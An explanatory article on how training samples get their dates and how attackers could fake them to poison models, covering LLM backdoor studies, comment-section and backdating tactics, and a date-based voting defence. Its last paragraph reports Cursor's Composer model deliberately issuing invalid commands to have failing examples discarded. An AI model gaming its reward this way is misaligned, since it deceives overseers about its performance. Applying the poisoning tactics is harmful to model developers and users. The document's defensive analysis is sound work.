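# How training data gets its dates, and which dates an attacker can fake

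## The dates a training sample can carry, and who sets them

Data poisoning means adding, changing or removing training data to change how the trained model behaves. Large language models are exposed to it because developers train them on text from the public web. Anthropic points out that anyone can post something there that may end up in a training set. An attacker may want a model to recommend one company over another, answer harmful requests, or produce nonsense whenever a certain phrase appears in a prompt. Researchers call this last kind of hidden trigger a backdoor.

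The attacker may not need much text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data of models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each document paired a trigger phrase with gibberish. The attack did not work reliably on any model with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every size, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The study left open whether the same holds for larger models or for behaviour more harmful than gibberish.

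Getting 250 documents into a training set is harder than writing them, but it looks feasible. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker who posts comments on other people's web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages in a recent web crawl. About 72% of the comments they inserted survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed developers' quality filters. Together, these rates give a 0.13% chance of success per page, so an attacker would need roughly 190,000 attempts to get 250 documents in, a number that automated commenting can make.

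Numbers like these are a problem for defences that are guaranteed to withstand only a fixed number of poisoned samples, since an attacker can usually post more. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, proposed measuring attacks by time instead. An attacker who starts today can post any amount of text from now on, but cannot have posted any of it last year. They therefore give every sample a birth date, the date it became available for collection, and build a defence that limits how much the samples from any one period can influence the model. This defence depends on accurate dates, as does a training cutoff or an evaluation that admits only recent material.

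### Five dates for one blog post

The creation time is when a user made an item, as recorded by the user's device or the service's server. The upload date, usually called the publication date for articles, is the posting date that a third-party site displays. The capture date is when a crawler or archive fetched a copy. The first-seen date is when a given collector first recorded the item, so two collectors can have different first-seen dates for the same text. The release date is the day a dataset's makers published its files, and it applies to the whole dataset.

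Suppose a blogger finishes a post on 3 August 2026 and publishes it on 6 August. Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies a large part of the web and publishes the copies, fetches the page on 12 August. An AI laboratory downloads the copies and first logs the post on 26 August. The post and the laboratory are invented, but the crawl is real. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the crawler ran from 7 to 20 August and that the archive came out on 24 August.

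| Date | For this post | Who sets it | What the laboratory learns from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation time | 3 August | The blogger's laptop or the blog's server | The blogger's claim |
| Upload date | 6 August | The blog's owner | The owner's claim |
| Capture date | 12 August | Common Crawl's crawler | The text existed by 12 August |
| Release date | 24 August | Common Crawl | The text existed by 24 August |
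| First-seen date | 26 August | The laboratory's own log | The text existed by 26 August |

The capture, release and first-seen dates each put an upper limit on when the post appeared. A crawler cannot fetch a page that does not exist yet, so the text it fetched on 12 August existed by then, whatever date the page displays. The capture date gives the tightest limit here, and the crawling software writes it, not the blogger. IIPC's *The WARC Format 1.0*, the file standard that web archives use, defines the capture date as the instant at which data capture began. The laboratory has to trust Common Crawl's clock and storage for that date, but only its own for 26 August.

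The other two dates are whatever the blogger claims. WordPress' *Scheduling posts and pages*, a tutorial for the blogging software, shows how an author can pick a past or future publication date from a calendar. The blog then usually sorts the post by that date. If our blogger had picked 14 March 2019, only the upload date would change among the five dates in the table.

Nothing in the table establishes the earliest date the post could have been written. If the post displays a date in 2019 and first appears in a crawl in August 2026, it may be a forgery, or it may be an obscure old page that no crawler had reached. The second case must be common, because 0.7 billion of the 2.14 billion pages in the August archive were at addresses that Common Crawl had never visited before, and presumably many of those had been online for years. The content sometimes sets a limit, since a post that discusses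 an event cannot predate it, but a careful forger leaves recent events out.

Wang and Feizi list three practical options for a sample's birth date. A company can use the actual creation time of its own users' data. Someone who scrapes the web can use the upload dates on third-party sites. A collector that gathers data continuously can use the time it first saw each sample. For the invented post, these dates are 3 August (if the company that runs the blogging service trains on its users' posts), 6 August and 26 August. The 23-day spread hardly matters to a defence that works on a scale of months. But the false date of 2019 makes the scraper's birth date wrong by more than seven years and leaves the other two unchanged.

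Wang and Feizi assume that attackers cannot directly set birth dates. That is reasonable for a collector's own log and for a creation time that comes from the company's server. For upload dates, it depends on the site. Google's *Schedule video publish time* gives two ways to make a certain date appear under a YouTube video. Users can upload the video on that date or schedule it to go public then, but neither method allows a past date. The assumption can fail for a self-run blog, where the attacker may also control the clock that sets the dates.

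Datasets do not always record enough to show which kind of date they carry. In the documentation for Oumi, a software library for training models, the Dolma text corpus has two optional date fields, one for when the original content was created and one for when the entry was added to the dataset. *Datasheets for Datasets*, a standard questionnaire for dataset makers, asks whether the collection period matches the period in which the content was created. Its example of a mismatch is a recent crawl of old news articles, according to the copy reprinted in *A Capability Maturity Model for Urban Dataset Meta-data* (2024). *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022), which answers such questions for another well-known corpus, describes a more extreme mismatch, a recent crawl of books from before 1919.

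Sometimes even the collection date is an estimate. *TABLET* (2025), a paper on a collection of table images, gives crawl dates for six older datasets and explains how its team determined them. For ToTTo, they asked one of the dataset's creators. For TabFact, they used emails and the date of the first preprint. For HybridQA, they saw that dates inside the tables became less common from February 2020 and took that as when collection stopped. For InfoTabs, they took the year from the project page and estimated the day.

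### Four ways a date can mislead

Backdating gives an item a date earlier than the true one, and it requires the ability to set that date. Blog owners and people who build programs both have this ability. VirusTotal's *Information about files*, the documentation of a malware-scanning service, warns that malware makers can fake the creation date inside a file. VirusTotal also records the date it first saw the file. To backdate that one, an attacker would have to alter VirusTotal's own records, just as forging a capture date would require tampering with the crawler or the archive. Backdating is the most damaging of the four for a defence that sorts samples by birth date, because text from a single week can pass for material that accumulated over years.

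Postdating gives an item a date later than the true one. A site owner can type in a later date. Search Engine Land, a trade publication, describes marketing teams that manipulate page dates to make old content look fresh to search engines. An attacker can also postdate an item without entering a false date, by delaying its publication. According to Google, if an owner uploads a video to YouTube as private and later makes it public, YouTube reports the time it became public as its publication time.

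Wang and Feizi's assumption allows this, since their attacker may choose when to insert a sample. By their definition, the birth date of a held-back video is still correct, because nobody outside could have collected it sooner; only its creation time is hidden. Relabelling something already public, by contrast, mostly affects evaluations that admit only material from after a model's training cutoff. An old article with a new date gets in, and the model may well have trained on it.

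A collector who distrusts the displayed date can try to estimate a better one. Google does this for its search results, combining several factors because any one of them can be unreliable. Site owners supply some of this information, so such an estimate makes careless errors less likely but doesn't rule out deliberate ones.

New content can also arrive under an old date. An attacker can do this even when the date was recorded correctly, by taking control of the content after someone else has dated it. Graf and colleagues cite an earlier demonstration by Carlini and colleagues that relied on datasets which list web addresses instead of including the files. An attacker who buys some of the listed addresses decides what the next person to download the dataset receives, while the list keeps its original date.

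Attackers may be able to backdate text more easily through comment sections. A comment posted in 2026 under a 2019 article sits on a page whose publication date is correct. If a pipeline applies that date to the whole page, the comment is dated seven years too early, and the commenter needs neither the site's password nor control of its clock. Graf and colleagues measured whether comments reach the training data but not what dates they carry, so how often this would work is unknown.

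Finally, an attacker can block a clean item so that it enters the data later. Wang and Feizi mention this as something an attacker who cannot set dates can still do. The attacker has to control either the upload or the collector's access to the item. Suppose someone keeps the invented blog offline from 7 to 20 August. The crawler misses the post and picks it up in a later crawl, so its capture and first-seen dates fall weeks or months later, even though the post is harmless and every clock is right. The upload date on the page would still be 6 August. If the attacker had instead prevented the blogger from uploading the post until later, that date would have moved too.

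Wang and Feizi count this as a demanding attack. They treat the blocked item as removed on its original date and inserted on the later one, so the attacker must have been active on both days, and the attack counts as having begun on the earlier date.

### When two records are the same item

To assign a first-seen date, a collector must be able to recognise an item it has seen before. The rule for doing so, called sample identity, can match items by address, by exact content or by nearly identical content. The IIPC's archive standard supports more than one such rule, because each captured page can carry the address the crawler requested and, in a separate optional field, a digest of the content. The digest is typically a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes.

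If the blog post's owner rewrites one paragraph on 20 September and the laboratory receives the new version on 2 October, the new version's first-seen date depends on how the laboratory matches pages. A laboratory that matches by address treats it as the same page and keeps the first-seen date of 26 August, which then also covers the new paragraph. One that matches by exact content computes a new fingerprint for the edited copy and dates it to 2 October, while the original keeps 26 August.

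Matching by address therefore lets anyone who can edit an old page effectively backdate new text. Matching by exact content prevents this. VirusTotal, for example, identifies a file by its SHA-256 hash, so a malware author who alters one byte has a new file with a new first-seen date. But honest edits also reset the date, so correcting a comma in a 2019 post makes the whole text look new. A poisoning defence can tolerate this error because it only makes old text look newer, but the same error is harmful in an evaluation that wants only fresh material.

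The two rules also give different results for copies. If another site reposts the blog post word for word, the copy counts as a new item under address matching but as the old one under exact matching. Paris and colleagues count 0.7 billion new pages by address, and that figure doesn't show how much of the text on those pages was new.

One compromise is to match text that is nearly the same, so that a changed comma doesn't break the match. This requires a threshold for how much of the text can change, and poisoned text can be short. The insertions that Graf and colleagues tested averaged 37.5 words, which would change a 1,500-word article by 2.5%. A threshold loose enough to allow routine edits could easily allow that too, and the insertion would then keep the date of the article around it.

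## HuffPost headlines: a poisoning defence that depends on dates

Wang and Feizi tested their date-based defence on headlines from HuffPost, a US news site formerly called The Huffington Post. A model classifies each headline by the section that published it, such as Politics or Travel. Every month, the operator collects new headlines, some of which an attacker may have written, and trains the model on them. The attack succeeds if the model puts a particular headline in the wrong section.

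### Why a limit on the number of samples fails

Wang and Feizi point out that earlier defences can withstand only a fixed number of poisoned samples, often at most 0.1% of the dataset. In their benchmark of 191,939 headlines, that is about 192, so the guarantee would not cover an attacker with 200 headlines on the site.

Getting 200 headlines onto HuffPost was probably not hard. The site had a network of more than 100,000 unpaid writers until January 2018, when it announced the network's closure (Fortune, 2018). In 2015 the company planned to add another 900,000 and let people publish with little or no editing (Fortune, 2015). All the headlines in the benchmark predate the network's end. One person can also pose as many users, a problem that Wang and Feizi raise for any dataset that users contribute to.

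A limit on the share of poisoned data has a different weakness, because the share an attacker needs shrinks as datasets grow. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough at every model size they tested. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text but only 0.00016% of the largest model's. A filter that could only detect poison above 0.001% of the text would have caught the attack on the smallest model and missed it on the largest.

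Time limits avoid both weaknesses. Wang and Feizi argue that the length of an attack will remain a good measure of its difficulty "as long as time travels remain fictional".

### Measuring an attack in months

Their two measures are earliness and duration. Both use the birth dates of the samples that the attacker inserted or removed, which may number three or three million. If t_first and t_last are the earliest and latest of those birth dates, and t_end is the time when data collection ends, then:

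earliness = t_end − t_first + 1

duration = t_last − t_first + 1

On the HuffPost benchmark, earliness and duration are measured in months. If collection ends in December 2017 and an attacker posts poisoned headlines from September to November that year, the attack has an earliness of four months and a duration of three. Because of the "+ 1", an attack confined to the final month has an earliness of one.

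For a given headline, a model is robust to an earliness of τ months if no attack that began within the last τ months can change its answer. It is robust to a duration of τ months if no attack lasting at most τ months can change its answer, whenever the attack happened. Neither definition limits the number of poisoned samples, so the attacker may fill a whole month with them.

The defence relies on the assumption that an attacker cannot directly set the birth dates of samples. If an attack runs from September to November, every sample the attacker inserts or removes must have a birth date in those months. Within that period, the attacker can choose when to post, what to write and which false labels to attach, and can also delay clean items by blocking them. An attacker who starts posting early enough can beat the defence even when all the dates are accurate.

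Wang and Feizi think HuffPost fits the assumption well because an attacker might submit a headline but could not give it a false publication date. They do not describe the site's publishing system. Some blogging software lets authors pick a past date, and in 2015 a HuffPost vice-president told Fortune that the company was giving its bloggers the "entire power of our content management system". It is unclear whether that included the date field.

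### A vote among monthly models

The defence itself, temporal aggregation, is simple:

1. At the end of each month, the operator gathers the headlines whose birth dates fall in that month.
2. The operator trains one new model, called a base model, on the headlines of the last n months.
3. To classify a headline, the operator runs the latest k base models and takes the section with the most votes. If two sections tie, the one that comes first in a fixed list wins.

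With n = 1 and k = 24, the vote at the end of December 2017 includes one model for each month from January 2016 to December 2017. Poison from September 2017 can affect only the September model. With n = 3, it can affect the September, October and November models, because all three are trained on September's headlines.

Training has to be deterministic, so that the same headlines always produce the same model. Otherwise a model whose training data the attacker hadn't affected might still change its vote when the operator retrained it, and the proofs would fail. Wang and Feizi make training deterministic by fixing the random seeds.

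The defence adds little computation. An operator who already retrains every month still trains only one model a month and reuses the older ones. Classifying a headline requires k models, but these can share most of their computation.

### What the two theorems guarantee

Wang and Feizi prove one theorem for earliness and one for duration. Suppose the vote comes out in favour of section y, and let y′ be any rival section. An attack with an earliness of at most τ months can have affected only the newest τ models, because every older model learned from headlines that predate the attack. In the worst case, all τ of these models switch to the rival. The answer is safe if, for every rival,

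C(y) ≥ C(y′) + min(τ, k) + e

where C counts the votes of the older models that the attack cannot have reached, and e is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The minimum is there because only k models vote.

For duration, old models are no longer safe, since a short attack could have happened two years ago. But the headlines of one month enter only n consecutive models, so poison from τ consecutive months can affect at most τ + n − 1 consecutive models. The answer is safe if, for every rival,

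C_s(y) ≥ C_s(y′) + min(τ + n − 1, k) + e

where C_s counts the votes outside a run of τ + n − 1 models that starts at month s. The condition has to hold for every possible starting month, because nobody knows when the attack took place.

With k = 24 and a unanimous vote for Politics, an attack that affects τ models leaves at least 24 − τ votes for Politics and gives a rival at most τ. Ignoring ties, Politics is safe as long as τ ≤ 12, so the guarantee covers up to 12 months of earliness for any n, or 11 if the rival would win a 12–12 tie. For duration, the condition is τ + n − 1 ≤ 12, so the guarantee covers 12 months with n = 1 and 10 months with n = 3. With n = 12 it covers only one month, because even a one-month attack affects 12 models.

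When the vote is split, the earliness guarantee depends on which models disagree. Suppose 18 models vote for Politics and six for World News, with n = 1. If the six are the oldest, the earliness guarantee covers only six months, because an attacker who switched the newest seven models to World News would leave Politics with 11 votes against 13. If the six are the newest, it covers 12 months, because the first six models a recent attack reached would already be voting for World News. The duration guarantee is six months in both cases, since an attack at the right time could hit only models that voted for Politics.

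A duration guarantee is harder to get than a guarantee against attacks that began recently. Any attack that began within the last six months has lasted at most six months, so an answer that is safe against every attack lasting up to six months is also safe against every attack that began in the last six months. But an answer that is safe against those recent attacks may not be safe against a six-month attack that began earlier.

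An operator can check both conditions for each headline from the votes, without knowing whether the training data is clean. If an attack of at most τ months can turn a clean dataset into a poisoned one, an attack of the same length can turn it back. So the theorems give the shortest attack that could change an answer in future if the data is clean, or that could already have changed it if the data is suspect.

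### Results on the headlines

The benchmark covers 71 months, from February 2012 to December 2017, and 41 sections of the site, with an average of 2,703 headlines a month. Wang and Feizi used the first 36 months only for training and tested on the 91,329 headlines from the remaining 35. For each test month, they used only models from earlier months, as an operator at the time would have had to.

They first measured the accuracy of a single model without any vote. Training on just the latest month gave the best overall accuracy, 54.09%, which they used as their baseline. Training on more months changed overall accuracy little, but the effect varied a lot between sections.

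| Section | Trained on latest month | Latest 6 months | Latest 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 54.09% | 53.47% | 53.15% |
| World News | 59.00% | 36.79% | 25.56% |
| Politics | 62.13% | 55.36% | 53.96% |
| Travel | 52.30% | 59.46% | 62.26% |
| College | 42.30% | 51.68% | 57.28% |

Travel and College benefit from more examples. World News suffers because old headlines predict new ones poorly. Most sections were also active in only some months, and a base model from a month without World News is unlikely to vote for it. So when votes split, the oldest models are probably often the ones that disagree, which is the unfavourable case for earliness.

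Wang and Feizi tried 20 combinations of n and k. With n = 1 and k = 24, the defence protected a sizable share of the test headlines against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, and against attacks that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. These figures are close to the 12-month ceiling for a unanimous vote. A headline counts as protected only if the model classifies it correctly and no attack within the limit could change that. Even the baseline model gets about 46% of headlines wrong, so a large part of the test set cannot count as protected.

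A larger k gives more protection, because the ceiling is half of k, or three months for k = 6 and nine for k = 18. It also lowered accuracy slightly, since a larger vote includes older models. A larger n made the duration guarantee much shorter and slightly reduced accuracy, so this benchmark gives no reason to choose it. It might be worthwhile for a task that changes more slowly or has less data per month.

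### What one backdated headline does

For these results, Wang and Feizi assumed that the data was free of poison and the dates were right. They did not test false dates, but the effect follows from the definitions. Suppose one headline from the attacker who posts from September to November 2017 carries a date in February 2016. Measured by birth dates, the attack's earliness rises from four months to 23, and its duration from three months to 22. Both are far above 12, so neither theorem gives a guarantee.

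The answer itself may still be safe. With n = 1, the attacker has reached four models, the three autumn ones and the one for February 2016, so a unanimous vote would fall to 20–4 at worst. Both measures depend on the earliest birth date, so one stray headline counts the same as 23 months of continuous poisoning.

An operator who suspects a few false dates can more usefully calculate how many base models an attack could change. Each backdated headline lands in one month and so affects at most n base models. If b headlines have false dates and the rest of the attack began τ months ago, at most τ + bn models change. A unanimous vote of 24 is safe if τ + bn ≤ 12, again ignoring ties. This bound is an inference from the method and does not appear in the paper.

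| Backdated headlines | Earliness covered, n = 1 | Earliness covered, n = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1 | 11 months | 9 months |
| 2 | 10 months | 6 months |
| 4 | 8 months | 0 months |
| 12 | 0 months | no guarantee |

So one backdated headline removes one month of protection with n = 1 and three months with n = 3. The table assumes the worst case, where a single headline is enough to corrupt a base model and the attacker spreads the false dates as widely as possible. But a month's model is trained on thousands of headlines, and corrupting it would presumably take more than one, though Wang and Feizi did not measure how many.

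Fake dates weaken the defence mainly by shortening the attack. Suppose it takes 100 headlines to turn one monthly model. To be sure of overturning a unanimous vote with n = 1, an attacker has to turn 13 models, which takes 1,300 headlines. If the dates are accurate, the attacker has to keep posting for 13 months, but an attacker who can choose the dates could post all 1,300 in an afternoon. Wang and Feizi suggest that a long attack also gives detection methods more data.

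Wang and Feizi mention that temporal aggregation with a small n also provides a guarantee based on the number of poisoned samples, for the same reason as earlier voting defences. A false date does not weaken this guarantee, since an inserted headline affects at most n models whatever its date. But with k = 24 and n = 1, it covers only 12 inserted headlines, and time limits were meant to avoid depending on such a small number.

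### When the operator builds the old models

A backdated headline can do this damage only if it gets into an old base model, which depends on when the operator builds those models. Wang and Feizi present the reuse of old models as a way to save training compute, but it also appears to protect against false dates. The following argument is inferred from how the method works, and they do not report it as a result.

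If an operator has run the defence since 2016 and saved each month's data and model, a headline's arrival date limits what it can affect, whatever date the page displays. This operator trained the February 2016 model in early March 2016, so a headline that first appears in December 2017 with a February 2016 date comes 21 months too late to affect that model. The operator can file the headline under December 2017, when it arrived. Filing it under February 2016 would not help the attacker either, because with n = 3 the next model will use nothing from before October 2017.

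A second operator starts in January 2018, downloads the whole HuffPost archive, sorts the headlines by the dates on the page and trains all 24 models at once. The false headline goes into the February 2016 model's training data along with the genuine ones. The vote has the same n and k as the first operator's, but anyone who could backdate headlines before the download could get false ones into every model's training data.

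The late starter is also vulnerable to deletions, which involve no false dates. For example, someone could get a genuine February 2016 headline deleted in December 2017. Wang and Feizi's assumption rules this out, because the headline's birth date is still February 2016, before the attack began. The assumption is reasonable only if the operator downloaded the headline before it was deleted.

The benchmark's data comes from a script that went through HuffPost's archive page by page and copied each article's headline, section and displayed date (Misra, 2022, *News Category Dataset*). When Misra first released the collection in 2018, the oldest headlines were already six years old, and the script could not determine when each had really appeared. Misra also dropped every section with fewer than 1,000 articles, which someone collecting month by month could not have done. Wang and Feizi's test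 thus simulates an operator who collects continuously, but it uses data from an archive sorted by claimed date.

There is no sign that anyone backdated HuffPost headlines, and the measured protection doesn't depend on whether anyone did, because it describes what would happen if the dates were right. Saved copies still matter, because rebuilding the old base models from the site today would produce different ones. HuffPost stopped maintaining an extensive archive some time after Misra's dataset was first released, and the updated version has about 200,000 headlines from before May 2018 but only about 10,000 from the four years after.

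Even the operator who began in 2016 may later have to rebuild the old models, for instance to use a better training method. Rebuilding is safe if the operator uses the monthly data saved at the time, but a fresh download would let in backdated headlines.

This protection does not cover RoBERTa, a language model that other researchers had already trained on a large amount of text. Wang and Feizi used it to turn each headline into a list of 768 numbers, and each monthly base model is a small classifier that works on those numbers. Poison in RoBERTa's own training data could affect all 24 votes at once, and the theorems would not account for it because they treat RoBERTa as a fixed part of the training method. RoBERTa also dates from 2019, so nobody could have run this particular system during the years it simulates.

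This limits how far the results apply to large language models, where poisoned web text enters during the first and most expensive stage of training. To protect that stage with temporal aggregation, a developer would have to train k complete models and find a way to combine their answers, since a majority vote works for 41 fixed sections but not directly for free text.

### Attackers who act over time

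An operator can also use continual learning, which means training one model on each new batch of data. Poison from one month can then persist in every later version, because the months no longer have separate models. Souly and colleagues taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then trained it on clean data for at least 1,700 further steps. The backdoor weakened slowly. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes a trigger designed to last, which kept 99–100% of its effect after further training on programming and mathematics tasks.

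Poison in one batch can also damage what a model learns from earlier and later batches. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, studied an attacker who can corrupt only one batch and cannot see the model or the other batches. They split a set of small photographs into five batches, each with two kinds of object, and corrupted the images in one batch. A model trained on all the batches together still recognised the other kinds of object as well as before, but a model trained on the batches in sequence got worse at recognising objects from both earlier and later batches.

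Their defence saves a copy of the model before each batch and tests the model afterwards for signs of poisoning. If the test finds any, the operator goes back to the saved copy and skips the batch. Temporal aggregation also stores models, but it can outvote a poisoned month without anyone identifying it, while this defence depends on detecting the poison.

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked when a defence is possible. They considered methods that train a single model and limit how far each new batch can move it. They described an attacker by how many of the T batches it poisons, how strongly it poisons each one, and whether the poison pushes the data in a consistent direction. If the attacker poisons a fixed fraction of all batches, with either a consistent push or unlimited strength, then for some problems no such method can guarantee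 that the model's error shrinks towards zero.

A model can be defended even against very strong attacks if the attacker can poison only a limited number K of batches. Hu and Duan compare the two most recent updates to the model and discard both if they look wrong. For linear models with poisoned labels, they prove that the remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to K²/T. In experiments on two image datasets, each split into 100 batches with ten poisoned at random, their test found every attack.

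Their K counts poisoned batches, which suits backdating better than duration does. Ten poisoned batches scattered over 100 can have a duration of nearly 100, but K is still ten. For temporal aggregation with n = 1, whether a vote can change likewise depends on the number of poisoned months, however far apart they are. A unanimous vote stays the same if half of the months are poisoned, ignoring ties. This doesn't contradict Hu and Duan's negative result, because they want a single model whose error disappears over time, whereas the vote only has to keep one answer the same.

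An attacker may also watch the model and adapt. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, calculated limits on the damage from someone who sees every update before choosing the next poisoned sample. The limits apply to estimating an average and to simple linear classifiers, including one that rates how helpful a chatbot's answers are. Each new sample has a fixed chance of being poisoned, between 1% and 5% in their image experiments.

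Wang and Feizi's theorems hold for every poisoned dataset within the time limit, including one that an attacker assembled month by month while watching the deployed model. The guarantee may therefore be broader than Bose and colleagues' description suggests. They describe the attacker as poisoning a finished dataset all at once, and so not adapting, which is accurate for the setup. The theorems would fail if the poisoned model changed what honest people wrote later, because the clean data would then be different too.

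The two approaches protect against different attackers. Temporal aggregation can limit the damage from someone who floods the site for a single month, which violates Bose and colleagues' assumption of a fixed poisoning rate. But it guarantees nothing against someone who poisons 1% of the headlines every month, or about 27 in an average month on HuffPost, because the poison eventually reaches every base model.

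These studies of continual or online learning all rely on the order in which data reaches the training process, not on sample dates. An attacker cannot change that order by typing a false date on a web page, unless a developer sets the order by sorting an old archive by its displayed dates.

Graf and colleagues suggest a way to use dates against poisoning, but have not tested it. A developer could compare copies of the same page from successive crawls and treat the page as riskier if new user comments have appeared in between. This relies on capture dates, so the date on the page would not matter.

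In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) tested the use of dates in a related problem, choosing which documents a model reads when it answers a question. They collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which the right answer had changed. What they call "poisoning" needs no attacker. It happens when a model that knows the current answer reads a genuine but outdated document and gets the question wrong. Ranking documents partly by how recent they were reduced these errors by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points when the dates were accurate. The benefit depended on reliable dates, and a site owner could presumably move an old page up the ranking by giving it a new date.

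## Chat logs and Git commits: creation times from a server and from a user's machine

A company that trains on its own users' activity can log when each message or click reaches its servers, so it doesn't need the dates that websites display. Wang and Feizi suggest using the creation time of such data as its birth date. For a chatbot, this date is hard to fake because the company's server records it. Git, the version-control system behind most public code, also records when a programmer made each change, but it takes the time from the programmer's own computer.

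### When an event happened and when it arrived

Suppose someone on a plane gives a chatbot's answer a thumbs-down at 22:40 on 30 September 2026. Their phone is offline, so the app doesn't send the rating until 07:15 the next morning, and the company's training pipeline reads it at 09:00. Engineers call 22:40 the event time, and 07:15 and 09:00 processing times.

The terms are standard in stream processing, which handles data that never stops arriving. *The Dataflow Model* (Akidau, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2015), a paper from Google, defines event time as when an event occurred, according to the clock of the system that generated it, and processing time as when a given point in the pipeline observes it. The event time essentially never changes, while the processing time gets later at every step. The paper does not assume that the clocks agree. If the phone in the example runs ten minutes slow,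 the event time is 22:30, and nothing in the record reveals the mistake.

The rating belongs to September by event time and to October by arrival time. An operator who trains one model a month and sorts by event time therefore has to decide when September is complete, without being certain, because another phone may still be offline. Akidau and colleagues give the example of someone who watches videos in the wilderness. The system has no way to predict when that person will reconnect and upload their viewing record.

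Stream processors deal with this by keeping a watermark, an estimate of the time up to which all events have arrived. When the watermark passes midnight on 30 September, the system treats September as complete and releases the result. The watermark can move too fast, and events that arrive after their period has closed are called late data. It can also move too slowly, because a single delayed item can hold back the whole pipeline.

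Akidau and colleagues illustrate late data with a program that adds up a stream of ten numbers in two-minute periods. For the period from 12:00 to 12:02, a 5 arrives on time, and the program releases a total of 5 once the watermark passes the end of the period. A 9 then arrives late, and the program corrects the total to 14. If other programs have already used the old total, it can also send them a retraction.

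If the thumbs-down arrives after the operator has trained the September model, the operator can drop the rating, count it under October or retrain the model. Retraining takes far more compute than correcting a sum and, as with the HuffPost archive, could let backdated data into an old model.

Counting it under October uses the arrival time as the event time, which Akidau and colleagues recommend when true event times are unnecessary or unavailable. The watermark is then exact and no data is late. The arrival time is the company's first-seen date, which a poisoning defence can use as the birth date.

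### What a false device clock can change

The Dataflow model is designed to handle genuine delays, so it accepts events with old timestamps. A rating from a phone whose owner has set the clock back looks just like one that arrived late because the phone was offline. If the pipeline sorts by device time, the owner can backdate data without tampering with the company's servers.

The operator can limit this by refusing events that arrive too long after their stated event time. With a limit of seven days, an attacker who starts on 3 October can date events no earlier than 26 September. On a monthly scale, false dates then add at most one month to the attack's earliness and one to its duration, however many there are. A unanimous vote of 24 one-month models, which covers 12 months of earliness when the dates are right, would still cover 11. This follows from the definitions, but nobody seems to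 have tested it. The operator also loses data from honest users who were offline for longer than a week.

The company often already has a tighter limit on when a rating was made. Nobody can rate an answer before the server has generated it, and the server can log when it did, so the true time of the rating must lie between that moment and the rating's arrival. A web crawler has no such lower limit for a blog post. The user's own messages leave hardly any gap, because a chatbot that runs on the company's servers cannot answer a message that has not arrived.

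An attacker can still choose when to send data and can spread it over many accounts. They could send all 250 poisoned documents from Souly and colleagues' experiments in one afternoon, but the server would date them to that afternoon unless the attacker got into the company's logging system.

### Old conversations with new messages

A conversation can last for months, and a training set may store it as a single sample. If the company keeps only one date per conversation, an attacker may not need to change the clock to give a message a false date.

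Akidau and colleagues call a similar grouping a session. With a timeout of 30 minutes, events at 13:02 and 13:20 fall into one session, and an event at 13:57 starts another. The grouping step drops the separate times and gives the first session a single time of 13:50, when its timeout runs out. Any time from 13:02 onwards would be valid for the watermark, but the choice matters more for a birth date.

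Suppose a user starts a conversation on 12 March 2025 and adds a message on 5 October 2026. If the company dates the whole conversation by its first message, the new text gets a date almost 19 months too early. Someone who took over old accounts could add text to their conversations and have it dated before the attack began, even though the server's clock was right. An attacker who instead started conversations in 2025 for this purpose would have had to plan that far ahead.

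If the company dates a conversation by its last message, new text can't get an old date, but the messages from March 2025 are dated October 2026. This becomes a privacy problem when the terms of service change. If new terms allow training on any conversation that is active after 1 October 2026, one more message makes everything the user wrote in that conversation in 2025 eligible too.

Dating each message separately avoids both problems but takes more bookkeeping. The chatbot's reply in October may depend on what the user wrote in March, so the pipeline would have to include the old messages as context without training the model to reproduce them.

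### A new model every few hours

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, shows how short the time between a user's action and the next model can be. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor trains it with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards actions that earn a higher reward. In a simplified version of their reward, a suggestion that the user accepts earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, its expected reward is

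0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model learns to show only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of the model and collect the data for the next training step. If requests arrived evenly through the day, that is 25 to 33 million requests per step.

Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they could release an improved version as often as every five hours. Software on the user's machine turns the user's actions into signals. Cursor's servers collect these signals, update the model, test it, and release it if the results are not noticeably worse than before.

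Backdating would gain an attacker little here, because Cursor wants nearly all the training data to come from the model version it is currently training. Older data makes training harder. Each record therefore has to be matched to a version only a few hours old. Even honest feedback may become harder to collect in time. Users currently respond to a suggested edit within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work on longer tasks, with users returning every few hours or less often. Feedback on a six-hour task could then arrive after a newer version has replaced the one that did the work.

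False feedback with accurate dates is a more plausible threat. Under the simplified reward, the model should learn to withhold a suggestion that 20% of users accept. But if fake users who always accepted made up more than 6.25% of the people who saw it, the overall acceptance rate would pass the 25% threshold and the model would learn to show it. Across all of Cursor's traffic, 6.25% is 25 million requests a day, but for a suggestion that appears only in a rare situation, it might be very few requests. Cursor's real reward is more complicated, so the threshold would differ.

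Both posts are about improving the product, and neither reports an attack by users, but the Composer post describes the model itself exploiting the data collection. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command, and Composer learned to issue one deliberately when it was likely to fail a task. Cursor fixed this by counting such commands as failures.

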